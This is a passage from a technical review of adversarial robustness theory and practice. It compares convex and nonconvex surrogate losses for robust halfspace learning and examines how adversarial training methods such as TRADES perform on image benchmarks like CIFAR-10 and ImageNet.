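Minimising a convex loss is fast, but the guarantee is weaker. Take the hinge loss with its kink at γ, max(0, 1 − α/γ), for inputs in the unit ball and weights of length at most 1. The best halfspace has no loss on examples with a margin above γ and a loss of at most 1 + 1/γ on the rest, so its average loss is at most (1 + 1/γ)·OPT. Every example that is not robust at radius 0.9γ costs at least 0.1. The minimiser's robust error at that radius is therefore at most

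10 · (1 + 1/γ) · OPT.

With γ = 0.1 the factor is 110, so the bound is below 100% only if OPT is below 0.9%. The perceptron has a similar guarantee for ordinary error, with a factor of order 1/γ.

A factor that grows as γ shrinks is probably unavoidable for any fast proper learner. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2019 that for some constant c > 0, no proper learner achieves a factor of (1/γ)^c in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/γ. The proof assumes NP ≠ RP and the sliding scale conjecture, both unproven. A nonconvex loss cannot avoid this limit in the worst case, so any advantage it has must come from assumptions about the data.

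### Convex losses on well-behaved inputs

Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, make such an assumption. They assume the inputs have mean zero, the same variance in every direction, and a density that is neither too high nor too low near the origin, as with the standard normal distribution. "Adversarial" in their title refers to the training labels, and nobody perturbs the inputs at test time. Let opt be the lowest ordinary error of any halfspace through the origin.

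They prove that stochastic gradient descent on a steep sigmoid loss reaches an error of O(opt) + ε, with a number of examples of order d/ε⁴ up to logarithmic factors. They also construct a noisy distribution on which no monotone convex loss does this. Its inputs are normally distributed, and the minimiser of every such loss has an error of at least order opt·√log(1/opt). The excess grows when distant inputs are more common:

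| Input distribution | Error of convex minimisers, at least of order | Ratio to opt at opt = 1% | Ratio at opt = 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | opt·√log(1/opt) | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Log-concave (exponential tails) | opt·log(1/opt) | 4.6 | 14 |
| Heavy-tailed, with s = 3 | opt^(1 − 1/s) | 4.6 | 100 |

The ratios leave out constant factors, so only their growth is meaningful. The parameter s measures how fast the tails fall off, and a smaller s means heavier tails.

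The construction works in two dimensions. It starts with labels from a true halfspace and changes them only at inputs farther than some distance Z from the origin, where the labels instead follow a second halfspace whose boundary crosses the true one at a steep angle. This flips roughly half of the distant labels. Z is large enough that the true halfspace still has error at most opt.

A convex loss is at least as steep at large wrong margins as anywhere else, and rotating the boundary changes a point's margin in proportion to its distance from the origin. The distant flipped points therefore contribute a term of order opt·Z to the gradient with respect to the angle, and the minimiser has to turn by an angle of at least that order before the other points balance it. For normal inputs, Z is of order √log(1/opt), which gives the bound. The same flipped labels work for every monotone convex loss.

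In a simplified version of the example, the second boundary is perpendicular to the true one, 2% of normally distributed inputs lie beyond Z, and the loss is the hinge loss, with weight vectors so short that margins almost never reach the kink. The minimiser then points towards the average of y·x, 3 degrees away from the true direction. Its error is 2.6%, compared with 1% for the true halfspace. If only two inputs in a million lie beyond Z, the ratio of the two errors rises from 2.6 to 3.7.

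A steep sigmoid is almost flat at large margins, so most distant points barely affect the gradient. But if it is too steep, only points very close to the current boundary matter, and all of those might have wrong labels. The proof therefore uses a sigmoid of width σ proportional to opt. With this width, every halfspace where the gradient nearly vanishes is within an angle of order σ of the best halfspace or its opposite. Gradient descent cannot get stuck anywhere else, unlike in the earlier two-input example with the ρ-margin loss. Since opt is unknown, the algorithm tries several widths and uses fresh examples to choose the best result.

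The constants are so large that, for normal inputs, the proof requires σ to be more than 30 million times opt, while the convex losses are worse by only a factor of order √log(1/opt). The theorem therefore separates two growth rates but does not predict which loss has the lower error on a given dataset.

The hinge and logistic losses fail, as in earlier examples, because all the inputs share one weight vector. They too are calibrated when there is no adversary, so calibration does not explain the difference either.

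The lower bound also holds for adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations if γ is at most opt. To first order, turning θ does not change its length, so the worst-case shift of γ‖θ‖ stays constant and the argument applies to the shifted convex loss. The minimiser's robust error is at least its ordinary error, which is of order opt·√log(1/opt) or more. The true halfspace's robust error is at most opt plus the share of inputs within γ of its boundary, and for normal inputs this total is below 2·opt. Adversarial training with a convex loss therefore also exceeds the best robust error by more than a constant factor.

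### Noise that a convex loss can handle

For milder noise, Montasser and colleagues give efficient algorithms for robust halfspaces that work for any input distribution. In the simplest case, the data is robustly realisable, meaning that some halfspace has no robust error. The weight vectors that classify all the training data robustly then form a convex set, and the ellipsoid method finds a point in it. Given a candidate θ, the algorithm looks for a perturbed training example that θ misclassifies. If it finds one, that example rules out half of the weight space, and the search continues in the other half.

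This algorithm does not minimise a surrogate loss. It works for any perturbation set if one can efficiently check whether a point is in the set and, if not, find a plane that separates the point from the set. Nonconvex sets are no harder, because a halfspace that is correct on a set of points is also correct on all their weighted averages. Montasser and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that being able to compute the robust loss of halfspaces efficiently is enough to perform an approximate version of this separation step.

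Their second algorithm allows random label noise and does minimise a convex loss. Suppose all inputs are more than γ from the boundary of a true halfspace, and each label flips with the same probability q < 1/2. The loss at a margin α is

(1 − λ)(1 − α/γ) for α ≤ γ, and λ(1 − α/γ) for α > γ,

where λ is slightly larger than q. Unlike the hinge loss, it keeps falling after the kink, at a lower rate.

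The case λ = q shows why this works. Let s be the score at an input, counted as positive on the side of the true halfspace. Beyond s = γ, a larger s lowers the loss on correct labels and raises it on flipped ones, and on average the two effects cancel exactly. For q = 0.1, the expected loss is

| s | −γ | 0 | γ/2 | γ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

The true halfspace attains the minimum loss, 0.18, at every input, so minimizing the loss at one input need not raise it at another. If another classifier's average loss exceeds 0.18 by z, then at most a fraction z/0.36 of the inputs have s ≤ γ/2, and the classifier's robust error at radius γ/2 is at most q + z/0.36.

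Montasser and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a bound of q + ε for all the usual norms, and they can replace γ/2 by any fixed fraction of γ below 1. This is compatible with Bao and colleagues' theorem because η is always q or 1 − q, never 1/2. Like the earlier result for ordinary error, their result requires the flipping probability to be known and the same everywhere.

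### Adversarial training under arbitrary noise

Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, analyse adversarial training itself. Previous guarantees for robust error had required data that some halfspace separates with a margin. Zou and colleagues allow arbitrary label noise and compare the cross-entropy loss, which is the logistic loss here, with the nonconvex loss

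e^(−α/σ) for α > 0, and 2 − e^(α/σ) for α ≤ 0.

They set σ to the perturbation radius and rescale the weights to a fixed length after every step. This loss resembles a sigmoid that falls from 2 to 0. Its supremum version satisfies the calibration criterion of Bao and colleagues by a wide margin. Its tolerance is 0.42 when γ = 0.1 and the input has length 0.5 and equally likely labels.

For inputs whose density is bounded above everywhere and below near the origin, the guarantees on robust error are as follows, up to constants and, for cross-entropy, logarithmic factors:

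| Perturbation norm | Cross-entropy | Nonconvex loss |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √OPT | OPT |
| Maximum | d^(1/4)·√OPT + d^(1/2)·OPT | d^(1/4)·OPT |

If OPT is 0.01%, its square root is 1%, a hundred times larger. The dimension matters for the maximum norm because more inputs can lie within the adversary's reach when many weights are nonzero. If the best weight vector has a single nonzero entry, its Euclidean length is 1 and the bound for the nonconvex loss is weakest, at d^(1/4)·OPT. The bound improves to a constant times OPT when the weights are spread evenly.

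The better guarantee needs more assumptions. In the Euclidean case, the best robust halfspace must have ordinary error at most of order γ, so the theorem does not cover heavy label noise with a small radius. For the maximum norm, that error must be at most of order γ/d, and γ must be at most of order d^(−3/4).

The table gives only upper bounds, so it does not prove that cross-entropy does worse. The example with distant flipped labels proves that convex losses can do worse, but for normally distributed inputs the disadvantage it proves is only a factor of order √log(1/OPT), much smaller than the gap between OPT and √OPT.

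Cross-entropy also does better when the data has a margin. If all inputs are at least γ₀ from the boundary of the best robust halfspace and the perturbation radius is (1 − ν)γ₀, Zou and colleagues obtain a robust error of order OPT/(νγ₀), up to logarithmic factors. This matches the hinge bound of 10·(1 + 1/γ)·OPT, which is for ν = 0.1.

The main negative results differ in what they assume and what they exclude:

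| Result | Target | Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | A robust classifier for a constructed task | The learner uses statistical queries | Efficient robust learning with any loss |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019 | A halfspace within a constant factor of OPT, Euclidean norm | Exponential time hypothesis | Proper learners much faster than 2^(1/γ²) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020, agnostic noise | A halfspace within a factor of 1.5 of OPT, maximum norm, slightly smaller radius | Gap-ETH | Proper learners whose power of d grows more slowly than 1/γ² |
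| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020, nonconvex descent | Ordinary error O(opt) on normal inputs | None beyond the stated setting | Reaching the target by minimising a monotone convex loss |

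## What the theory says about adversarial training in practice

Image classifiers' accuracy under attack (robust accuracy, or one minus robust error) is far lower than their accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). Awasthi and colleagues warn that the losses used in practice carry no guarantee, and that minimising them may not lower robust error. If it does not, uncalibrated losses could be part of the reason for the gap. Most of the evidence points to other causes, although few experiments isolate the effect of the loss.

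### Robust accuracy on current benchmarks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Many researchers consider AutoAttack the most reliable test, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on each benchmark. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 lets the adversary change each value by up to about 3% of its range.

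| Benchmark | Norm and radius γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | Maximum, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's internal features after training, so the latest records did not come from a new loss. No model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024. The true robust accuracies may be lower than the table shows, because AutoAttack can miss perturbations that would fool a model.

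### Which premises hold for deep networks

The best models come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who attack each training image with ten steps of projected gradient descent and train on up to 300 million synthetic images. Their loss is TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019). It adds a penalty to the loss on the clean image if the network's output changes under attack. Other recipes apply cross-entropy directly to the attacked image. We can compare these practices with several assumptions of the negative theorems.

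Convexity holds in the relevant sense. Cross-entropy is convex in the network's scores, although not in its weights, and the theorems concern the scores.

The problem remains for deep networks, even though they are not linear. The negative results for supremum losses cover networks with one hidden layer, and deeper networks can also represent the functions that those proofs use.

The counterexample carries over to benchmarks, which have more than two classes. Suppose an image is equally likely to have the label "cat" or "dog". Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of 1/2. A tiny difference then decides the prediction, and if that difference changes sign within the adversary's reach, the robust error is 100% instead of 50%. With more labels, the problem arises when the most probable ones tie. If the probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%, the best robust error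 is 60%, but a network that ties the first two can have a robust error of 100%. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* also proves negative results for several families of multi-class losses.

The inner maximisation is approximate. Gradient steps find a perturbation with a high loss, but not necessarily the highest, so the training loss can be far below the supremum loss. For example, in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 against an attack that takes a single gradient step. By the end of training, the network classified 94% of test images correctly under that attack and none under a stronger one. This failure is unrelated to calibration, because the network never came close to minimising the supremum loss.

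Finally, the theorems concern the minimum over the whole distribution, whereas training uses a finite sample. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* notes that consistency is an asymptotic property, so it gives no guarantee for a classifier learned from finitely many examples. This difference matters for networks that can fit their training data. Each training image usually appears once, with one label, so the training set by itself contains no label noise. If training images with different labels are also more than 2γ apart, some function has zero robust error on the training set, and a large enough network can bring the supremum loss there close to zero. A convex loss then works as well as any other, because a near-zero supremum loss implies a near-zero robust error on the training set, and any errors on new images must come from poor generalisation.

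Convex losses are therefore also uncalibrated for networks, but whether this matters depends on the data. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* calls the standard counterexample, in which both classes fill the same small ball, "fairly atypical".

### Are differently labelled images far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes on four image datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the maximum norm.

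| Dataset | Radius γ | 2γ | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The training distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues removed three of 73,257 images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. In Restricted ImageNet, they found three duplicate pairs and two very noisy images.

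If two classes are at least 2γ apart, they prove that a robust classifier exists by writing one down. Its score at x is

f(x) = [distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class] / 2γ.

At a positive example, the second distance is 0 and the first is at least 2γ, so the score is at least 1. Moving x by less than γ changes each distance by less than γ and the score by less than 1, so the score stays positive. The same argument works for negative examples. On such data, the lowest robust error is zero, and convex adversarial training is consistent over all classifiers. Yang and colleagues also cite studies that used optimal transport to look for unavoidable robust error on standard datasets and found none at typical radii.

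This is the main argument against blaming the loss, but it is weaker than the table makes it look. The table describes samples, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and in high dimensions samples can be far apart even if their labels are pure noise. Suppose we draw 50,000 images the size of those in CIFAR-10, choosing each of their 3,072 values at random between 0 and 1. The chance that even two of them are within 0.9 of each other in the maximum norm is about 1 in 20,000. If we then label the images by coin toss, the sample easily passes the separation test, but no classifier can have an expected robust error below 50% on new images.

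Clean accuracy gives better evidence about label noise. If an image's most probable label has a probability of at most 0.6, any classifier has at least a 0.4 chance of getting it wrong. The best ordinary classifier errs on 0.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, so at most about 1.25% of them can be this ambiguous. The same calculation gives upper limits of 10% for CIFAR-100 and 22% for ImageNet. The true shares are probably much smaller, because classifiers also make avoidable errors.

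So CIFAR-10 has little label noise before an attack. But whether convex losses are consistent depends on the noise that remains after an optimal attack, and there is little evidence about that. The best robust error on CIFAR-10, 24.7%, would still be possible if almost half of the attacked images were equally likely to have either of two labels.

Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. If natural photographs of another class resemble such images closely enough, the two classes are not 2γ apart in the full distribution, even though they are in the sample. Yang and colleagues' measurements make a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 plausible but do not prove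 that one exists.

### Other explanations of the gap

Comparing robust accuracy on training and test images shows where most of the robust error arises. Yang and colleagues report the following robust accuracies for standard adversarial training under a ten-step attack.

| Dataset | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (larger network) | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| SVHN | 79.9% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 43.5% |
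| Restricted ImageNet | 90.5% | 82.3% |

On CIFAR-10, minimising the convex loss produced a network that was robust on almost all of its training images but on fewer than half of the test images, which is a failure to generalise. On SVHN, the network was also not robust on a fifth of its training images. Calibration cannot explain this either, because apart from a few images the training set is separated, so some classifier has almost no supremum loss on it. Optimisation and the size of the network are more likely reasons.

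Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is a standard way to improve generalisation. With standard adversarial training on SVHN, it raised robust test accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9% and lowered robust training accuracy from 79.9% to 64.4%. On CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference with the same training method. Dropout helped more with TRADES, raising robust test accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on SVHN and by 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-10.

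Networks also lose robustness when trained too long, which researchers call robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test images typically peaks soon after the learning rate is first reduced, then falls. In an experiment by Robey and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks had a robust accuracy of 46.7% at its best checkpoint and 39.9% at the end of the same run, which used the same loss throughout.

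More training data helps adversarial training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and stresses the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted a formula in which the loss falls as a power of network size and of the amount of data, towards a floor that depends on image quality. A larger run guided by the formula reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, three points above the previous record.

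The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, roughly people's accuracy on the attacked images. By the paper's 2024 estimate, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 then-current processors. On this account, today's networks fall short mainly because they are too small and inefficient, and the last 10% is out of reach because the attack has changed those images so much that their labels are wrong.

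Calibration is relevant again in these runs, however, because each network saw nearly every image only once. It could not memorise the labels, and its training loss was close to its loss on the distribution it was learning. This is much closer to the setting of the theorems than repeated training on 50,000 images is. All the runs used the same loss, so they cannot show whether another loss would have a lower floor.

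A convex loss can raise the robust error at a coin-toss image from 50% to 100%. If a tenth of attacked images were coin tosses, a rough estimate is that this would add at most about 5 percentage points to the overall robust error. For comparison, the gap between clean and robust accuracy for the best CIFAR-10 model is 18 points. The estimate ignores images that are only close to a coin toss, which can also cause errors if training stops short of the minimum.

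### What changing the loss has achieved

Three groups have changed the training objective for theoretical reasons and tested the new objective on deep networks. None trained a network on the supremum ρ-margin loss or the shifted sigmoid loss, which are consistent over all classifiers.

TRADES rests on splitting the robust error into two parts: the clean error, and the share of examples that the classifier gets right but the adversary can flip. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues minimise the average of

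φ(y·f(x)) + max over permitted x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ),

where φ is a loss that is calibrated for ordinary classification, such as the hinge or logistic loss. The first term deals with clean error. The second ignores the label and is large if the score changes sign near x. A smaller λ puts more weight on robustness.

They prove that this objective bounds the robust error of a classifier minus the lowest *clean* error of any classifier. That difference can be large even for the most robust classifier. In their example, the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the label changes after every interval of length γ. A classifier that follows the labels has no clean error but a robust error of 100%. Always predicting +1 gives a clean error and a robust error of 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error. The bound therefore cannot be small on such data.

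The two-class objective nevertheless avoids the failure at η = 1/2. With the logistic loss and λ = 1, the first term averages at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 for any score. If the adversary can flip the prediction, f(x)·f(x′) is zero or negative for some x′, so the second term is also at least 0.69 and the total is at least 1.39. A classifier with a constant score of 1.5 around x has a lower total, 1.05. The negative theorem does not apply because the second term depends on a product of two scores, which makes the objective nonconvex in the scores even though φ is convex.

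The version for deep networks loses this advantage. To handle many classes, Zhang and colleagues replace the second term with a measure of how much the output probabilities at x and x′ differ. Implementations commonly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two outputs are the same. At a coin-toss input, giving both labels a probability of 1/2 everywhere near x minimises both terms, and small fluctuations around 1/2 change the predicted label but hardly raise either term. Robey and colleagues likewise attribute the lack of calibration in TRADES to its divergence term.

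Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, started from a multi-class version of the supremum ρ-margin loss. Because that loss is nonconvex, they replaced it with a smoother upper bound, the sum of two terms:

- a loss from the cross-entropy family, applied to the clean image;
- a constant ν times the largest change, within the adversary's reach, in the differences between the right class's score and the others.

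The parameter τ selects a loss from the family, and τ = 1 gives ordinary cross-entropy. The CIFAR-10 experiments used τ = 0.4, and other common values, including 1, gave similar results.

The guarantee bounds the excess robust error in terms of the smooth loss's risk minus the lowest risk of the supremum ρ-margin loss. Since the smooth loss is larger, this difference need not go to zero even when training succeeds. With two classes and τ = 1, for example, it cannot fall below 0.35 at an input where both labels are equally likely. The smooth loss also has the same weakness as other convex losses. For τ between 0 and 1, its first term is convex in the margin and its second is zero for constant scores, so a score of zero everywhere near such an input is optimal. Calibration therefore cannot explain any gain from using this loss.

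Robey and colleagues changed the attack. In standard adversarial training, the attacker raises the same cross-entropy loss that the defender lowers. With many classes, this can lead the attacker to choose a perturbation that causes no error when another would. In an example adapted from theirs, there are ten classes and the first is correct. One perturbation gives the first class a probability of 0.11, the second class 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. The prediction is still right, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the first class 0.49 and the second 0.51, which causes an error with a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and so doesn't find the error.

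In Robey and colleagues' method, the attacker instead maximises the amount by which some wrong class's score exceeds the right class's, running a separate search for each wrong class. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting image. They call this a non-zero-sum game because the two sides pursue different objectives.

With two classes, the change makes no difference. Cross-entropy is then a decreasing function of the margin, so both attackers choose the same perturbation. The non-zero-sum formulation therefore solves a problem that arises only with more than two classes, and it does not fix the failure of convex losses at inputs where both labels are equally likely.

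The table compares each method with the baseline from the same paper. Wide ResNets and ResNet-18 are standard image networks, and APGD is a stronger version of projected gradient descent.

| Change | Network and dataset | Attack | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 20-step gradient | 47.0% | 56.6% |
| Smooth loss | Largest Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 57.1% | 57.8% |
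| Smooth loss | Largest Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 29.9% | 31.1% |
| Smooth loss | Wide ResNet, SVHN | AutoAttack | 57.8% | 58.1% |
| Non-zero-sum, best checkpoint | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | APGD | 44.4% | 44.3% |
| Non-zero-sum, last checkpoint | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | APGD | 42.6% | 44.1% |

The baseline for the smooth loss is TRADES, and the others are standard adversarial training.

TRADES shows by far the largest gain, but the gain is smaller in later comparisons. When Robey and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method and attacked with APGD, TRADES reached 43.3%, one point less than standard adversarial training. Some of the original gain may therefore come from robust overfitting in the baseline or from the weaker attack used in the original evaluation. TRADES also has a parameter, 1/λ, that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised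 it from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 27% to 51% and clean accuracy fell from 91% to 82%.

The smooth loss brings small but consistent gains, and clean accuracy also rises by 0.2 to 2.5 points. This is the best controlled of the comparisons, because Mao and colleagues used the same networks and training procedure for both losses and averaged over three runs. Even so, they say that generalisation remains a key issue.

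The non-zero-sum method mainly prevents the decline late in training. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong objective for the attack. The experiment covers one dataset and one network, and the explanation cannot extend to two-class problems, where the method leaves the attack unchanged. The attack is also useful for testing. With 30 steps and no restarts, its estimates of robust accuracy on nine leading CIFAR-10 models were within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's.

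Another experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests why researchers avoid the calibrated losses. They trained networks without an adversary on the mean absolute error, which for two classes is the plain sigmoid loss. On CIFAR-10 the networks reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for cross-entropy, but on CIFAR-100 they reached only 9.0%, compared with 70.9%. They report that the loss is difficult to optimise for deep networks on complex datasets. An adversary would probably make training harder still, and this difficulty could outweigh the theoretical advantage of a calibrated loss.

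### How to judge a trained model

A practitioner should judge a model by its robust error under strong attacks that it did not train against. A low training loss is reassuring only if the inner attack was strong, as the network that fell from 94% to zero shows. Even good attacks give different results. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 0.7 to 1.6 points higher under a 40-step gradient attack than under AutoAttack, depending on the network and the training loss.

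Measuring robust error on the training images with the same attack also helps. If the error is low on the training images but high on test images, the model needs more data, regularisation or earlier stopping, and a calibrated loss is unlikely to help much. If the error stays high on the training images after the loss has stopped falling, the network may be too small, the optimiser may be stuck, or the loss may favour non-robust scores.

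To tell these cases apart, one can look at inputs with scores near 0 or, with many classes, inputs where the top two scores are nearly equal. The theory predicts that a convex loss fails because small scores change sign under perturbations the adversary can make. With two classes, a quick test is to move the decision threshold slightly away from 0 and measure the robust error again on held-out data. If the error falls substantially, the small scores were part of the problem. If the adversary can instead push many examples far onto the wrong side of the threshold, the cause is something else.

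Adversarial training with a convex loss is most likely to go wrong on inputs whose labels are ambiguous. Ordinary datasets give each input one label, so finding these inputs requires several people to label the same examples, ideally including some attacked ones. If people disagree about an attacked image or no longer see the original class, γ is too large for that image, and counting the model's answer as an error is misleading. For the remaining ambiguous inputs, comparing cross-entropy with a calibrated loss or letting the classifier abstain is worth trying.
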